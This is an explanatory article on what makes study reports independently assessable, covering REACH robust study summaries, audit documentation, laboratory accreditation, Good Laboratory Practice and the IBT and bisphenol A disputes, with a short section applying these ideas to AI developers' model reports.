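# Evaluation reports that third parties can independently assess: what the standards require, how often they are met, and how they apply to AI developers' own tests

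## What a report must let an outsider do

An independently assessable report gives enough detail about a study or test for someone who took no part in it to judge its methods and conclusions. Regulators, audit overseers and laboratory accreditation bodies have rules for such reports. Most of these rules cover cases where a party with an interest in the result runs or pays for the test, and those who have to rely on the result see only a document. For example, chemical companies supply the safety data on their own substances, and listed companies pay the firms that audit their accounts.

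This arrangement can produce biased results even when nobody lies, because someone must choose the doses, decide which animals to leave out of the analysis and word the conclusion. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* (2016), a study of what European chemical companies disclose, cites earlier research in which conflicts of interest biased such judgements, sometimes unintentionally.

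The outsider is a third party, someone who neither ran the study nor has a stake in its result. Usage varies, and the US Department of Defense's *QSM Version 6.0* (2023), a quality manual for environmental laboratories that work for the military, also counts suppliers of reference materials, who may have an indirect part in the testing. In an independent assessment, the third party judges the study from the evidence supplied rather than from trust in the author.

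### The definition in European chemicals law

The best-known attempt to specify how much such a report must contain is in REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company, called the registrant, must supply safety data and show how people can use the substance safely. Much of its evidence consists of laboratory studies whose reports are long and technical. Summaries are meant to reduce how much of this material an assessor has to read. According to ECHA's *Final Report of the Study on the Role of Robust Study Summaries* (2023), which the consultancy Yordas Group wrote, a single registration can involve more of these reports than an assessor could get through in reasonable time.

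Article 3 of the regulation, in the copy that REACH Online hosts, defines three documents. A full study report (point 27) is a complete description of the activity that produced the information, either the published scientific paper or the report of the laboratory that did the test. A robust study summary (point 28) should let a reader assess the study independently, with little need for the full report. A study summary (point 29) condenses the full report and need only contain enough for a reader to assess the study's relevance. ECHA expects robust summaries for key studies, the ones on which a conclusion about a hazard is based.

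Point 28 begins with "a detailed summary of the objectives, methods, results and conclusions". Point 29 has the same four headings, so a reader couldn't tell the two kinds of summary apart by their tables of contents. The first difference is the word "detailed", which is vague.

The phrase "of a full study report" means that a fuller account must exist. Article 10 requires the registrant to lawfully possess the full report or have permission to refer to it. But point 27 counts a journal paper as a full study report, and journal papers often leave out the data on individual animals, which a robust summary cannot then restore.

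The definition requires "sufficient information to make an independent assessment of the study", so the amount of detail needed depends on that use. It gives no page count or list of required items (ECHA's guidance and the OECD's reporting templates fill that gap). Point 29 requires only enough information to assess relevance, which means whether the study bears on the question, with the right substance, the right kind of harm and a suitable species. An independent assessment must also cover whether the study was sound. The assessment is of the study, not the substance, so a reader may find nothing wrong with a study and still dispute the safety conclusion that the registrant draws from it.

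The last phrase, "minimising the need to consult the full study report", means that readers may still need the full report when the summary cannot settle a question. Point 28 gives nobody a right to see it. Under Article 30 of the regulation, a company that shares the cost of a new test can have the full report within two weeks of paying, but a university toxicologist or a campaign group has no such right.

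The definition doesn't specify who the reader is. An ECHA assessor and a member of the public both start from the summary, but the public's copy has some details removed. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* examined what ECHA's website showed in September 2015 about repeated-dose toxicity, the harm that follows from exposure over weeks or months. The study sampled 60 substances and excluded one that had far more records than the rest. For the other 59, it could not identify the source of 118 of 147 key-study records, or 80%. Most of these records rested on company reports, whose authors and titles were withheld under the website's publication rules. The study concluded that, because registrants only have to summarise unpublished reports, an outsider cannot verify that the summaries include everything relevant.

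ECHA checks every registration for completeness, to see that the required information is present. It uses a separate compliance check to assess whether that information satisfies the law, so a registration can be accepted without meeting the legal requirements.

### Reporting quality, reliability and truth

Suppose a registrant writes, "Substance X caused no adverse effects in rats at 100 mg/kg per day." That statement alone does not provide "sufficient information", because a reader can do little except decide whether to believe it.

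Suppose the registrant writes this instead. The laboratory gave groups of ten male and ten female rats substance X, 98.7% pure, by stomach tube every day for 90 days, at doses of 0, 30, 100 and 300 mg per kilogram of body weight. A pathologist who did not know each rat's dose examined every liver. At 300 mg/kg, seven of the ten females had enlarged liver cells, compared with none of the ten untreated females. At 100 mg/kg, the pathologist saw no difference from the untreated animals. Two females in the 100 mg/kg group died in the third week, and the laboratory attributed the deaths to dosing accidents and excluded both animals from the analysis.

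The conclusion has not changed, but a toxicologist can now examine the evidence for it, including whether the two deaths were really accidents. Either a slip of the tube or a poison can kill a rat, and the post-mortem findings should show which did. The exclusions also weaken the result. If the dose harms one female in ten, the chance that all ten animals in a group escape harm is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With eight animals left, it is about 43%. A finding of "no effect" in eight rats is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size, and a reader of the one-sentence version would not have known to check for this.

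Reporting quality, reliability and truth are easily confused. Reporting quality is how completely and accurately a report describes the methods and findings. It rose steeply between the two versions, although the study was the same. Reliability is how sound the study itself was. A careful laboratory may describe good work in one uninformative line, and a report may openly state that a poor study used three animals per group and no untreated controls. Truth is whether substance X is harmless at that dose. A sound and fully reported study can still get this wrong, either by chance in a small group or because rats break the chemical down differently from people.

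An outsider can judge the quality of reporting by reading the report. They have to infer reliability from what the report contains, which they can't do if it contains too little. The reliability of the one-sentence version is therefore unknown rather than low. No document can establish by itself whether its findings are true.

### The tests in auditing and laboratory accreditation

The rule for US auditors defines the reader more exactly than REACH does. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, sets it out in *AS 1215*, whose latest amendments take effect on 15 December 2026. An auditor's file must contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what procedures the audit team performed, when and how extensively it performed them, the results, the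 evidence it obtained and its conclusions. The same reader must be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) explains where this requirement came from. The Board adapted it from US government auditing, where experienced auditors had long reviewed audits in which they took no part. A new law on listed companies had just created a similar reader, the PCAOB's own inspector. Some commenters argued that only a partner with many years of experience could follow a whole audit file. The Board required only a reasonable understanding of auditing and study of the company's industry and the accounting questions relevant to it. The Irish edition of the international standard, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), also requires practical audit experience.

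The experienced auditor gets the working file, which contains far more than a summary. If the team tested a sample of invoices, the file must identify them, for instance as every 40th invoice from number 452 onwards, so that a second auditor could pull the same ones. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions, which the wording of point 28 does not require. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), the British edition of the international standard, adds that the reader should be able to understand the significant professional judgements behind the conclusions. It does not require auditors to document every matter they considered.

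This level of detail comes with restricted access. The PCAOB expects the file's readers to be supervisors, inspectors, successor auditors and a few others, such as advisers to the company's audit committee. Shareholders, whom audits exist to protect, read the auditor's published report but don't see the file.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, requires records that make it possible to repeat the work. According to the IEC (2017), one of the standard's two publishers, those who use it to recognise competent laboratories include laboratory customers, regulators and accreditation bodies. The *ISO/IEC 17025 Assessment Worksheet* (2021) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body, summarises the clause on technical records. For each piece of work, the laboratory must record the results, the date, who did and checked the work,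 and whatever affected the result and its uncertainty. Staff must write down observations, data and calculations as they make them, and any later correction must leave the original entry traceable.

The likely reader of those records is a technical assessor from the accreditation body or a colleague in the laboratory. Third parties have less access than in either of the other two systems. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), information from the laboratory's work is confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. The standard therefore sets the most demanding test for records, that the work can be repeated from them, but leaves the decision to show them with the customer, who is often the party whose claim an outsider wants to check.

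### Four kinds of check

REACH refers to assessing a study, the auditing standards refer to understanding the work and confirming that it was done, and ISO/IEC 17025 refers to repeating the work. Recomputing a result from its data is a fourth, separate ability. A report that supports one of these abilities may be useless for another.

| What the outsider wants to do | What it takes | Where to find it |
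|---|---|---|
| Appraise the method | Design, materials, group sizes, exclusions, statistical methods, results for each group | A good robust study summary |
| Recompute the result | The value for each animal, invoice or measurement, and every step of the calculation | A full study report with its data tables, or the laboratory's records |
| Repeat the study | The complete procedure, the same test material, suitable equipment, money | Laboratory records that satisfy ISO/IEC 17025 |
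| Verify that the work took place as described | Original dated records, names, instrument logs, and someone with the authority to inspect them | An audit file or a laboratory archive, usually through an inspector |

Appraisal requires the fewest resources of these and is the one that summaries best support. Its weakness is that appraisers cannot assess what a report omits. For example, a toxicologist can criticise the exclusion of two rats only if the report mentions it.

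A summary sometimes contains enough data for a reader to recompute a result. In the invented study, a reader can take the counts for the females, seven of ten against none of ten, run Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small tables of counts) and get a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. That would confirm the registrant's arithmetic, but not that the pathologist really counted seven. If the registrant had reported a change in average liver weight, a reader would need the weight of every liver to recompute the averages.

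Repeating a study may well be the strongest check in chemistry or calibration, but in toxicology the law can prevent it. Under Article 26 of REACH, a company that wants to register a substance must not repeat studies on vertebrate animals if another company registered the substance less than 12 years earlier. The rule spares animals and money, but it also means that nobody may ever repeat the decisive rat study, so more depends on the report of the first one. Even where a repeat is possible, it doesn't establish whether the first laboratory did its job, because an invented result can turn out to be correct. If the two results disagree, the reader has to appraise both studies.

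Verifying that the work took place should be a separate check, because a false report can pass the others. The US Department of Defense manual prohibits a long list of laboratory practices, most of which would leave no sign in the report. Staff may not create data for an analysis they never performed (known as dry-labbing), reset an instrument's clock so that a late sample appears on time, turn off the instrument's audit trail, or delete failed quality checks from the record. They also may not repeat a failed quality check until it passes instead of finding out what is wrong.

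That last practice produces a report in which every number is a real measurement. An instrument that passes its check only one time in ten has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of passing at least once in seven attempts. If it does pass, an outsider who appraises the method will find that the instrument passed, and one who recomputes the result will get the same figure. Only a log of all seven attempts would reveal the failures. The manual therefore requires more than documentation. Laboratories must train staff in these rules every year, carry out in-depth monitoring, and tell their accreditation body about any violation within 15 business days of discovering it.

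Auditing has gone furthest in requiring the record itself to show that the work was done. Under AS 1215, the file must clearly demonstrate that someone in fact performed it. The PCAOB at first wanted to borrow a stricter rule from Californian law, which presumes that the auditor did not do undocumented work unless the auditor can prove otherwise. The Board dropped the presumption after commenters raised fears about its effect in court cases, but it kept most of the substance. When the file has a gap, the auditor must produce persuasive other evidence. An oral explanation alone does not qualify, and in general neither does a checklist with every step initialled. Chemical safety studies have a similar discipline called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on planning, recording, quality assurance and archiving.

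### AI model reports

AI developers are now in much the same position as a chemical registrant. A developer usually tests its own model and publishes the results in a model report, also known as a model card or system card. The report typically gives scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. "The model scored 31%, below our threshold for concern" is the counterpart of the single sentence about rats. To appraise it, a reader has to know about elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. Weak elicitation can produce a reassuring score for much the same reason that eight rats can produce a reassuring "no effect". To recompute the score, a reader needs the model's answers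 and the rules for grading them. Repeating the test requires access to the same version of the model, which may exist only inside the company, and verifying that the test ran as described requires the logs. These prompts, outputs, code, settings and logs make up the evaluation record, the AI equivalent of a full study report, and the developer holds it. Reporting standards such as STREAM list what a model report ought to contain, but an outsider who wants to examine the evidence behind the report has to ask the developer for the rest.

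## Keeping the records behind a report

The full study report behind a robust summary is itself condensed from the laboratory's notebooks, instrument printouts and tissue slides, so anyone checking the summary has to work back towards those records. If the laboratory threw its notebooks away or never filled them in, a checker can only compare the summary with the report, and the two may agree because one was copied from the other. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is meant to ensure that the original records exist and that an outsider can follow them.

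### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Until the mid-1970s, regulators mostly accepted safety reports without question, according to *Development in the 1970s*, part of a Research Quality Association training course. Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), near Chicago, was then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*.

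Mistakes and inconsistencies in the safety data prompted an expert from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to visit IBT. According to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, the visit uncovered problems including animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and fabricated records. The data had raised suspicion, but someone had to visit the laboratory to find the cause. RQA also notes that a wider FDA survey found such problems at other laboratories.

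The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later acknowledged that it had registered some pesticides based on falsified data from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), and that many of them needed lengthy retesting. In 1983, a federal court found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the first good laboratory practice (GLP) rules in 1978. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted an international version in 1981, which it revised in 1997, and the EPA issued its own rules in 1983.

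### From the study plan to the final report

Under the revised principles in the OECD's *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998), a study starts with a written plan. The plan gives the study's purpose, the substance, the animals and the reason for choosing them, the doses, the measurements, the statistical methods and the records the laboratory will keep. The study director signs and dates it before the work begins. The principles define this date separately from the experimental starting date, when the laboratory collects its first data, so a later reader can confirm that the laboratory chose its doses and statistics before it had any results. The reader needs the plan itself to check this, because the dates required in the final report don't include the plan's date.

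One person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study. Investigators at other sites can supervise the work done there, but the director still approves the plan and the final report. This makes it hard for a laboratory to blame a gap in the record on a colleague at another site.

Raw data are the original records of what staff observed and did, or verified copies of them. As under ISO/IEC 17025, staff must make entries at the time of the work and keep the original readable when they correct it. A technician who changes a liver weight from 14.2 g to 12.4 g must also give the reason, and sign or initial and date the change. Computer systems must keep an audit trail that records the same details. The OECD has since added guidance on computerised systems, cloud computing and, in December 2024, IT security, according to *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice*, a list from Germany's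 risk assessment institute, BfR.

The principles separate intended changes to a study's plan from accidents. An amendment is an intended change, such as an extra blood test. The director must justify and sign it, and the laboratory keeps it with the plan. A deviation is an unintended departure from the plan, which would probably include the dosing accidents in the previous section's invented rat study. Someone must describe, explain and date it, and the laboratory keeps it with the raw data. The director must also assess how far it damaged the study. The dates on amendments and deviations show whether each change came before or after the results it affects.

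The final report describes the substance, materials, methods and results, including calculations and statistical significance. It must contain all the data the study plan called for and state where the laboratory will store the underlying records. The director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data. Any later correction needs a signed amendment that gives the reason, but reformatting the report for a regulator doesn't count as a correction.

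### Quality assurance, archives and inspection

Each laboratory must have a quality assurance unit, whose staff may not take part in any study they check. They verify that the plan has the required contents, inspect the work, and compare the final report with the raw data. They then sign a statement that goes in the report and lists the dates of their inspections, the phases of the study they inspected, and the dates they reported the results to management and the study director. The statement doesn't have to describe what they found.

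Quality assurance staff answer to the laboratory's management, so they are independent of the study but not of the company. They are not third parties, and neither is a separate review team inside an AI developer. Their statement covers only the final report. The principles do not require them to check a journal article or regulatory summary that someone later writes from it.

When a laboratory finishes or abandons a study, it archives the plan, raw data, samples, specimens and report. It also keeps records of its quality assurance inspections, staff training and equipment calibrations, along with old versions of its standard operating procedures (the written instructions for routine tasks) and a master schedule of its studies. An inspector can use the schedule to ask about a study that began but never produced a report.

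The archive has weaknesses. The principles leave the retention period to national authorities, and laboratories need only keep samples while they remain fit for analysis. If a laboratory closes without a legal successor, its archive passes to the sponsors of the studies, who are often companies with an interest in the results.

Government inspectors visit laboratories periodically. Under the guidance in the European Union's *Directive 2004/9/EC* (2004), they check that the quality assurance unit works independently, that the study director signed the plan, and that the results in reports match the raw data. A visit usually includes an audit of at least one study, and regulators can request an audit of a particular study. The aim is to reconstruct the study from its records, according to RQA's *Monitoring Authority Responsibilities*. However, the guidance allows laboratories to know the date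 in advance, and it says inspectors "should not concern themselves with the scientific design of the study", which is for the regulator who receives the data to assess.

### Using one study in many countries

GLP also makes a study usable abroad. Under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data, a regulator in Canada must accept data from a pesticide study done in India if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's Test Guidelines, and if India's inspection programme has passed an OECD evaluation. The Test Guidelines prescribe how to carry out particular tests. The Canadian regulator can still draw its own conclusions about the pesticide.

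The decisions behind the system legally bind member countries, according to *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), a post by the inspectorate of the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. Seven countries outside the OECD are full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The duty to accept data applies only to types of product that the national inspection programme covers, according to the OECD.

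Companies therefore needn't repeat a test for each market, but a regulator may have to rely on a study from a laboratory its own staff have never seen. It trusts the foreign inspectors, who look at only some of the laboratory's studies.

### What GLP proves

The best-known dispute over GLP concerns bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in polycarbonate plastics and food-can linings that can act like estrogen. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority had declared BPA safe at then-current exposures, mainly on the basis of a few industry-funded GLP studies. They gave much less weight to hundreds of studies by academic and government scientists, who rarely followed GLP and often reported harm at low doses. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) objected that GLP sets rules for record-keeping but not for the quality of the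 design, the skills of the technicians or the sensitivity of the measurements.

Their strongest evidence concerns positive controls, which are groups of animals given a substance with a known effect to show that the experiment can detect that effect. Two GLP studies of BPA gave some animals diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, and reported that it had no effect on any outcome. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program rejected both studies as unusable, and perfect records would not have made them usable.

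Rochelle Tyl, who directed several of the criticised studies at the research institute RTI International, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that vom Saal himself had recommended the DES dose, and that nobody had replicated the effect it was supposed to produce. She may be right about DES, but in that case those two studies had no working positive control, and a reader still can't tell whether BPA was harmless or the test was insensitive.

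Tyl's own mouse study used estradiol, a natural estrogen, which produced effects such as earlier puberty in females. Myers and colleagues argued that the dose, around 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, was so high that the mice must have been insensitive. Tyl answered that she had chosen it because it produced the fullest range of effects, and that in earlier work a tenth of that concentration in the feed had increased the weight of the uterus. This is a good answer for the uterus, but estradiol hadn't changed prostate weight, one of the main effects in dispute, in those earlier studies.

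Both sides overstate their case about the rules. The OECD principles do require qualified staff and training records, although Myers and colleagues give the impression that they don't. Tyl writes that GLP requires "verification of valid study design", but the OECD text only requires quality assurance staff to check that the plan contains the required information. For example, a plan must give a reason for the choice of animal, but a poor reason would meet that requirement. Safety studies usually take their design from a Test Guideline, so the complaint about outdated methods is mostly about the guidelines.

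The better argument for GLP is that it lets other people find errors and fraud. Tyl stresses that GLP laboratories must keep all their data, including negative results that academic laboratories often leave unpublished, and that inspectors can examine the data and penalise violations. Peer reviewers normally see only a manuscript. Tyl cites more than 30 documented cases of data manipulation or fraud in three years among peer-reviewed studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Fraud has also occurred under GLP. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry testing, points to the Craven Labs case in the 1990s, more than a decade after the first US rules. Tyl also writes that "anyone" can reconstruct a GLP study afterwards, but in practice only people whom the laboratory or the law lets into the archive can do so.

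GLP is therefore good evidence that records exist and some evidence that the report matches them, but weak evidence that a study could have detected the harm in question. Regulators have often treated it as stronger evidence than that, and many assessors grade studies with Klimisch scores, which favour GLP work. The OECD (2025) now says in its guidance that relevant and reliable research data may carry as much weight as guideline studies. The expert group that wrote the guidance included Scott Belcher and Laura Vandenberg, who co-wrote the Myers paper, and representatives of Bayer and the American Chemistry Council.

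### Tracing one number

A dispute over Tyl's mouse study shows what the records are for. Her 2009 article gives an average prostate weight of 74.4 mg for one group of untreated males at 18 weeks of age. The critics thought this far too heavy and suspected that the dissectors had left other tissue on the glands. They also questioned the age of the mice, which mattered because Tyl had used it to explain part of the high weights. Vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, noted that the original paper had put these mice at about 14 weeks and that Tyl had told an FDA hearing they were 24 weeks old.

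An outsider can start by checking the article's arithmetic. The average weights it gives for the two parts of the gland, 28.8 mg and 45.6 mg, add up to 74.4 mg. For another group of untreated males in the same study, the parts add up to 72.3 mg, but the table gives 71.9 mg for the whole gland, a gap too large to be due to rounding. There may be an innocent explanation, such as missing measurements for a few mice, but an outsider can't confirm it from the averages alone.

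To go further, a checker needs the documents that GLP tells the laboratory to keep.

| Question | Document that answers it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average right? | The weight for each mouse, with the calculation and any exclusions | Nobody can recompute the average |
| Did someone weigh this gland? | The original weighing record, initialled and dated | The typed weight has no source |
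| Was the mouse untreated? | The list assigning mice to groups, and the key to the dose codes | The weight belongs to no known group |
| How old was it? | The birth record and the date of dissection | The three published ages remain unexplained |
| Was all of the tissue prostate? | The dissection procedure in force that day, with the preserved tissue | The critics' suspicion remains open |
| Was the balance accurate? | The calibration record | An error affecting every weight could go unnoticed |

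If the original weighing record were lost, the chain of records could not be restored. A checker might work out a mouse's age from breeding records, or judge the balance by its calibrations before and after, but nobody can weigh a fresh gland again years later. The key to the codes is nearly as important. Tyl's technicians worked without knowing the doses, which protected the measurements from bias but means that their records may not show which mice were untreated.

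Tyl reported that examination of the preserved tissue found no sign of extraneous material. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Tyl (2010) explained that the ages in the original paper were approximate, and that ages within the generation in question varied by up to three weeks because the parents had mated on different days. She added that in 2009 FDA auditors had spent 11 days with the data and records of her rat and mouse studies and made no findings against the studies. Such an audit can establish the mice's ages, but not whether the mice were sensitive enough to reveal an effect of BPA. Vom Saal and Myers had called for scientific experts to review the original data, but under the OECD principles only people authorised by the laboratory's management have access to the archive.

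## Writing a robust study summary

Most people who rely on a chemical safety study see only its summary, not the full report or the archive. Someone at the registrant or a consultancy writes the summary by filling in an electronic form, and that person may not be a specialist in the test. In the survey behind ECHA's *Study on the role of Robust Study Summaries in hazard assessment* (2022), about 30% of respondents said they worked with these summaries outside their own field more than half the time.

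### When the law requires one

REACH requires more data as tonnage rises, with thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. For example, an acute fish test becomes a standard requirement at 10 tonnes and a 90-day rat study at 100. Article 10, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, requires robust summaries "if required under Annex I". That annex covers the chemical safety assessment, which registrants must carry out from 10 tonnes. ECHA's *How to report robust study summaries* (2023), the agency's manual for registrants, doesn't mention this threshold and calls for a robust summary of every key study. An ordinary study summary is enough for supporting studies and for physical and chemical properties such as boiling point.

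If there is only one study of an effect, the registrant summarises it. If there are several, under Annex I the registrant should normally use the one that gives rise to the highest concern, after considering how well each was conducted and whether the species was relevant (reachonline.eu, *Step 1*). The chosen study sets the derived no-effect level (DNEL), the exposure that people should not exceed. If three rat studies found harm starting at 300, 100 and 30 mg/kg per day, the third would normally become the key study, and a registrant who preferred one of the others would have to justify the choice.

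The rule makes it harder for a company to pick its most reassuring study, but the company still judges each study's quality and can dismiss an alarming one as unreliable. If it does, ECHA tells it to submit a summary that sets out the study's weaknesses and to flag the study as disregarded. Readers then at least know that the study exists. Some companies have no single decisive study and instead combine several sources (weight of evidence) or use data from a similar chemical (read-across). They must write a robust summary of every study they use.

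### The templates and the software

The OECD Harmonised Templates are standard sets of fields for reporting test results, with a different template for each type of test. Registrants must use IUCLID, a program ECHA developed with the OECD that presents the templates as screens to fill in. Survey respondents named the consistent format as one of the main strengths of robust summaries, since an assessor always knows where to look for a given fact.

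The manual also advises that each summary stand alone, without references to other summaries. Authors should avoid advocacy and leave out anything they know about the substance that isn't in the full report. If they copy text from the report, they should paste it one sentence at a time and check that each sentence is relevant. Authors whom ECHA interviewed needed an hour or less to summarize a short test, such as acute oral toxicity, and up to ten hours for a 90-day rat study.

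### A thin entry and an adequate one

In an acute fish toxicity test under OECD Test Guideline 203, fish spend 96 hours in water containing different concentrations of a chemical. The main result is the LC50, the concentration that kills half of them. The two entries below describe the same test. The substance and all the details are invented.

| Block | Thin entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
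| Administrative data | Key study, reliability 1 | Key study, experimental result, 8 to 12 March 2021. Reliability 2, because the concentration in the water fell during the test |
| Data source | Company report | Study director, laboratory, sponsor, report number and date |
| Guideline | OECD 203 | OECD 203, 2019 version. Deviation: water 1 °C too warm for three hours on day two |
| GLP | Yes | Yes, certificate in the report. The preliminary test was not under GLP |
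| Test material | Substance Y | Substance Y, batch 0417, 98.2% pure, main impurity 1.1%, evaporates from water |
| Methods | Rainbow trout, 96 hours | Rainbow trout about 5 cm long, two tanks of five fish at each of five concentrations, two control tanks, no solvent, water analysed at the start and every 24 hours |
| Results | LC50 1.4 mg/L | LC50 0.8 mg/L from measured concentrations (1.4 mg/L nominal), with deaths in each tank |
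| Validity criteria | (blank) | Met: no control fish died, and oxygen stayed above 80% of saturation |
| Conclusion | Not very toxic to fish | Very toxic to fish |

The two conclusions differ because one uses the nominal concentration and the other uses the measured concentration. The nominal concentration is the amount of chemical the laboratory put in the water, and the measured concentration is the amount it found there by analysis. Much of substance Y evaporated, so on average the fish were exposed to only about 55% of the nominal concentration. EU law classifies a chemical as very toxic to aquatic life if its acute LC50 is 1 mg/L or less. The thin entry wrongly puts substance Y's LC50 above that threshold, and nothing in the entry would alert an assessor to the mistake.

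The adequate entry would also include a table of results, again invented.

| Nominal concentration (mg/L) | Mean measured concentration (mg/L) | Deaths in tank A | Deaths in tank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | None detected | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 4.0 | 2.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

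A reader can recompute the LC50 from these numbers. Two of ten fish died at a measured 0.55 mg/L and eight of ten at 1.1 mg/L, so the LC50 should lie about halfway between the two concentrations on a logarithmic scale. That is the square root of 0.55 × 1.1, or about 0.8 mg/L.

Both deaths at 0.55 mg/L occurred in tank B. The combined figure of two in ten would not show this, and an assessor might want to know whether something was wrong with that tank. The oxygen readings make suffocation unlikely. In ECHA's experience, registrants who summarise this test often leave out the tank-by-tank record of deaths and of abnormal appearance and behaviour.

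### What an assessor needs from each block

Without the administrative data, an assessor can't tell how much of the company's safety case depends on the test, or whether the result came from an experiment or a computer estimate. This block also contains the registrant's own grade for the study's reliability, usually a Klimisch score. ECHA advises authors to fill in the grade last, because they will understand a report's weaknesses better after summarising it.

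A grade without reasons gives an assessor little to check, so the summary has a separate field for the rationale. For this field, the manual distinguishes a deviation, where the laboratory departed from the test guideline, from a deficiency, where the report leaves something out. The warm water in the invented fish test was a deviation. If the laboratory's report had given no temperatures, that would have been a deficiency, and an assessor could not have told whether the water was too warm.

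The data source identifies the full report. If this information is incomplete, an assessor may not know which document to ask for, or may mistake two summaries of one study for two studies that agree.

Test guidelines change, so an assessor needs a guideline's version as well as its name to know which rules the laboratory followed. If the deviations field is blank, an assessor can't tell whether the laboratory followed the rules exactly or the author forgot to fill it in. Toxicity and environmental tests done after 1 June 2008 must comply with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Authors should look for the GLP certificate in the report, check its period of validity, and state whether any part of the study fell outside GLP. Otherwise, an assessor can't know whether there should be records to inspect for the whole study.

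The block on test material shows whether the laboratory tested the substance that the company sells. A sample that is 80% pure could be toxic because of the other 20%, and an unstable one could have broken down in storage before any animal received it. According to ECHA's final report on its review of robust summaries, the consultancy Yordas compared registrants' summaries with the full studies and judged that 40 of the 59 shortcomings in this block affected the interpretation of the results or the conclusion about the hazard. It judged that none of the 47 shortcomings in the study dates had either effect.

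The methods show whether the test could have detected harm. An assessor needs to know the species, the number of animals in each group, the doses and the reason for choosing them, the duration, the method of chemical analysis and the statistics. If the highest dose in a 90-day rat study was very low, a finding of no effect means little. The laboratory's analysis of the water is the crucial detail in the invented fish test.

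The manual asks for results at every time point in environmental tests and for full dose-response data in repeated-dose studies. Assessors use the dose-response data to look for a pattern across doses. If a summary reports only the highest dose without harm, they can't tell whether effects were already building up at lower doses.

Validity criteria are the conditions a test must meet to be valid under its guideline. Under OECD 203, no more than 10% of the control fish may die (or one fish, if there are fewer than ten), and the oxygen in the water must stay at or above 60% of saturation. If the validity criteria field is blank, an assessor can't tell whether the fish died from the chemical or from poor conditions in the tanks.

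Finally, the conclusion should follow from results that the reader can see. The manual gives a model conclusion for a 13-week rat study. Rats at 250 mg/kg per day had slightly lower red blood cell values, but rats at higher doses did not, and the values were within the range seen in untreated rats from earlier studies. The author therefore treats the change as harmless and sets the no-effect level at 1,000 mg/kg per day. This is reasonable, but a reader can check it only if the summary includes the figures from those earlier studies, which the manual calls for when a conclusion depends on normal variation.

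### Pick-lists, blanks and tables

Many IUCLID fields are pick-lists, from which authors choose an answer. Software can check and compare these answers more easily than free text, and authors are less likely to forget a detail when the form has a field for it. The final report found 38 harmful shortcomings in the study design block for tests of how chemicals behave in the environment, where authors had to write more free text. It found four in the same block for tests on fish and other organisms, which relies mostly on pick-lists. Yordas therefore recommended more pick-lists, although the two kinds of test also differ in complexity. However, an unusual study may not fit any of the options. Survey respondents also complained that some options were poorly described, and several registrants in the comparison had picked the wrong one.

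A blank field can mean either that the laboratory's report lacks the information or that the author failed to copy it. ECHA therefore tells authors to write "no information available" in the first case, and the final report recommends "not specified" for the same purpose. But writing either phrase takes less effort than searching a long report, and an assessor who suspects that an author didn't look has to get the laboratory's report to check.

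The hardest choice is how much raw data to put into tables. The fish test needs only a dozen counts, but 40 measurements from each of the 80 rats in this report's earlier invented study would produce 3,200 values, and a toxicology report can run to more than 1,000 pages. ECHA asks for different levels of detail depending on the test. For repeated-dose studies, it asks for group results for all major measurements. For reproductive toxicity studies, it also asks for individual results, which the registrant can put in an attached file or supply in the full report. For tests of how chemicals build up in fish, it asks for everything a reader needs to recalculate the result.

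Evaluators in the survey wanted more tables. Some called tables of organ weights and tissue findings essential for judging whether effects increase with dose. Authors complained that IUCLID made tables difficult to enter and sometimes changed their layout, which discouraged them from supplying what assessors most needed. Some users from campaign groups and research complained instead that summaries could be so detailed that they were hard to search.

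### What happens after submission

Before submitting a registration, a company can run IUCLID's Validation Assistant, which checks the file against a set of rules. The company must correct any failure under "Submission Checks", or ECHA will not accept the file. "Quality Checks" only produce warnings about common inconsistencies and gaps. After submission, ECHA applies the completeness rules itself, and its staff verify part of the file by hand.

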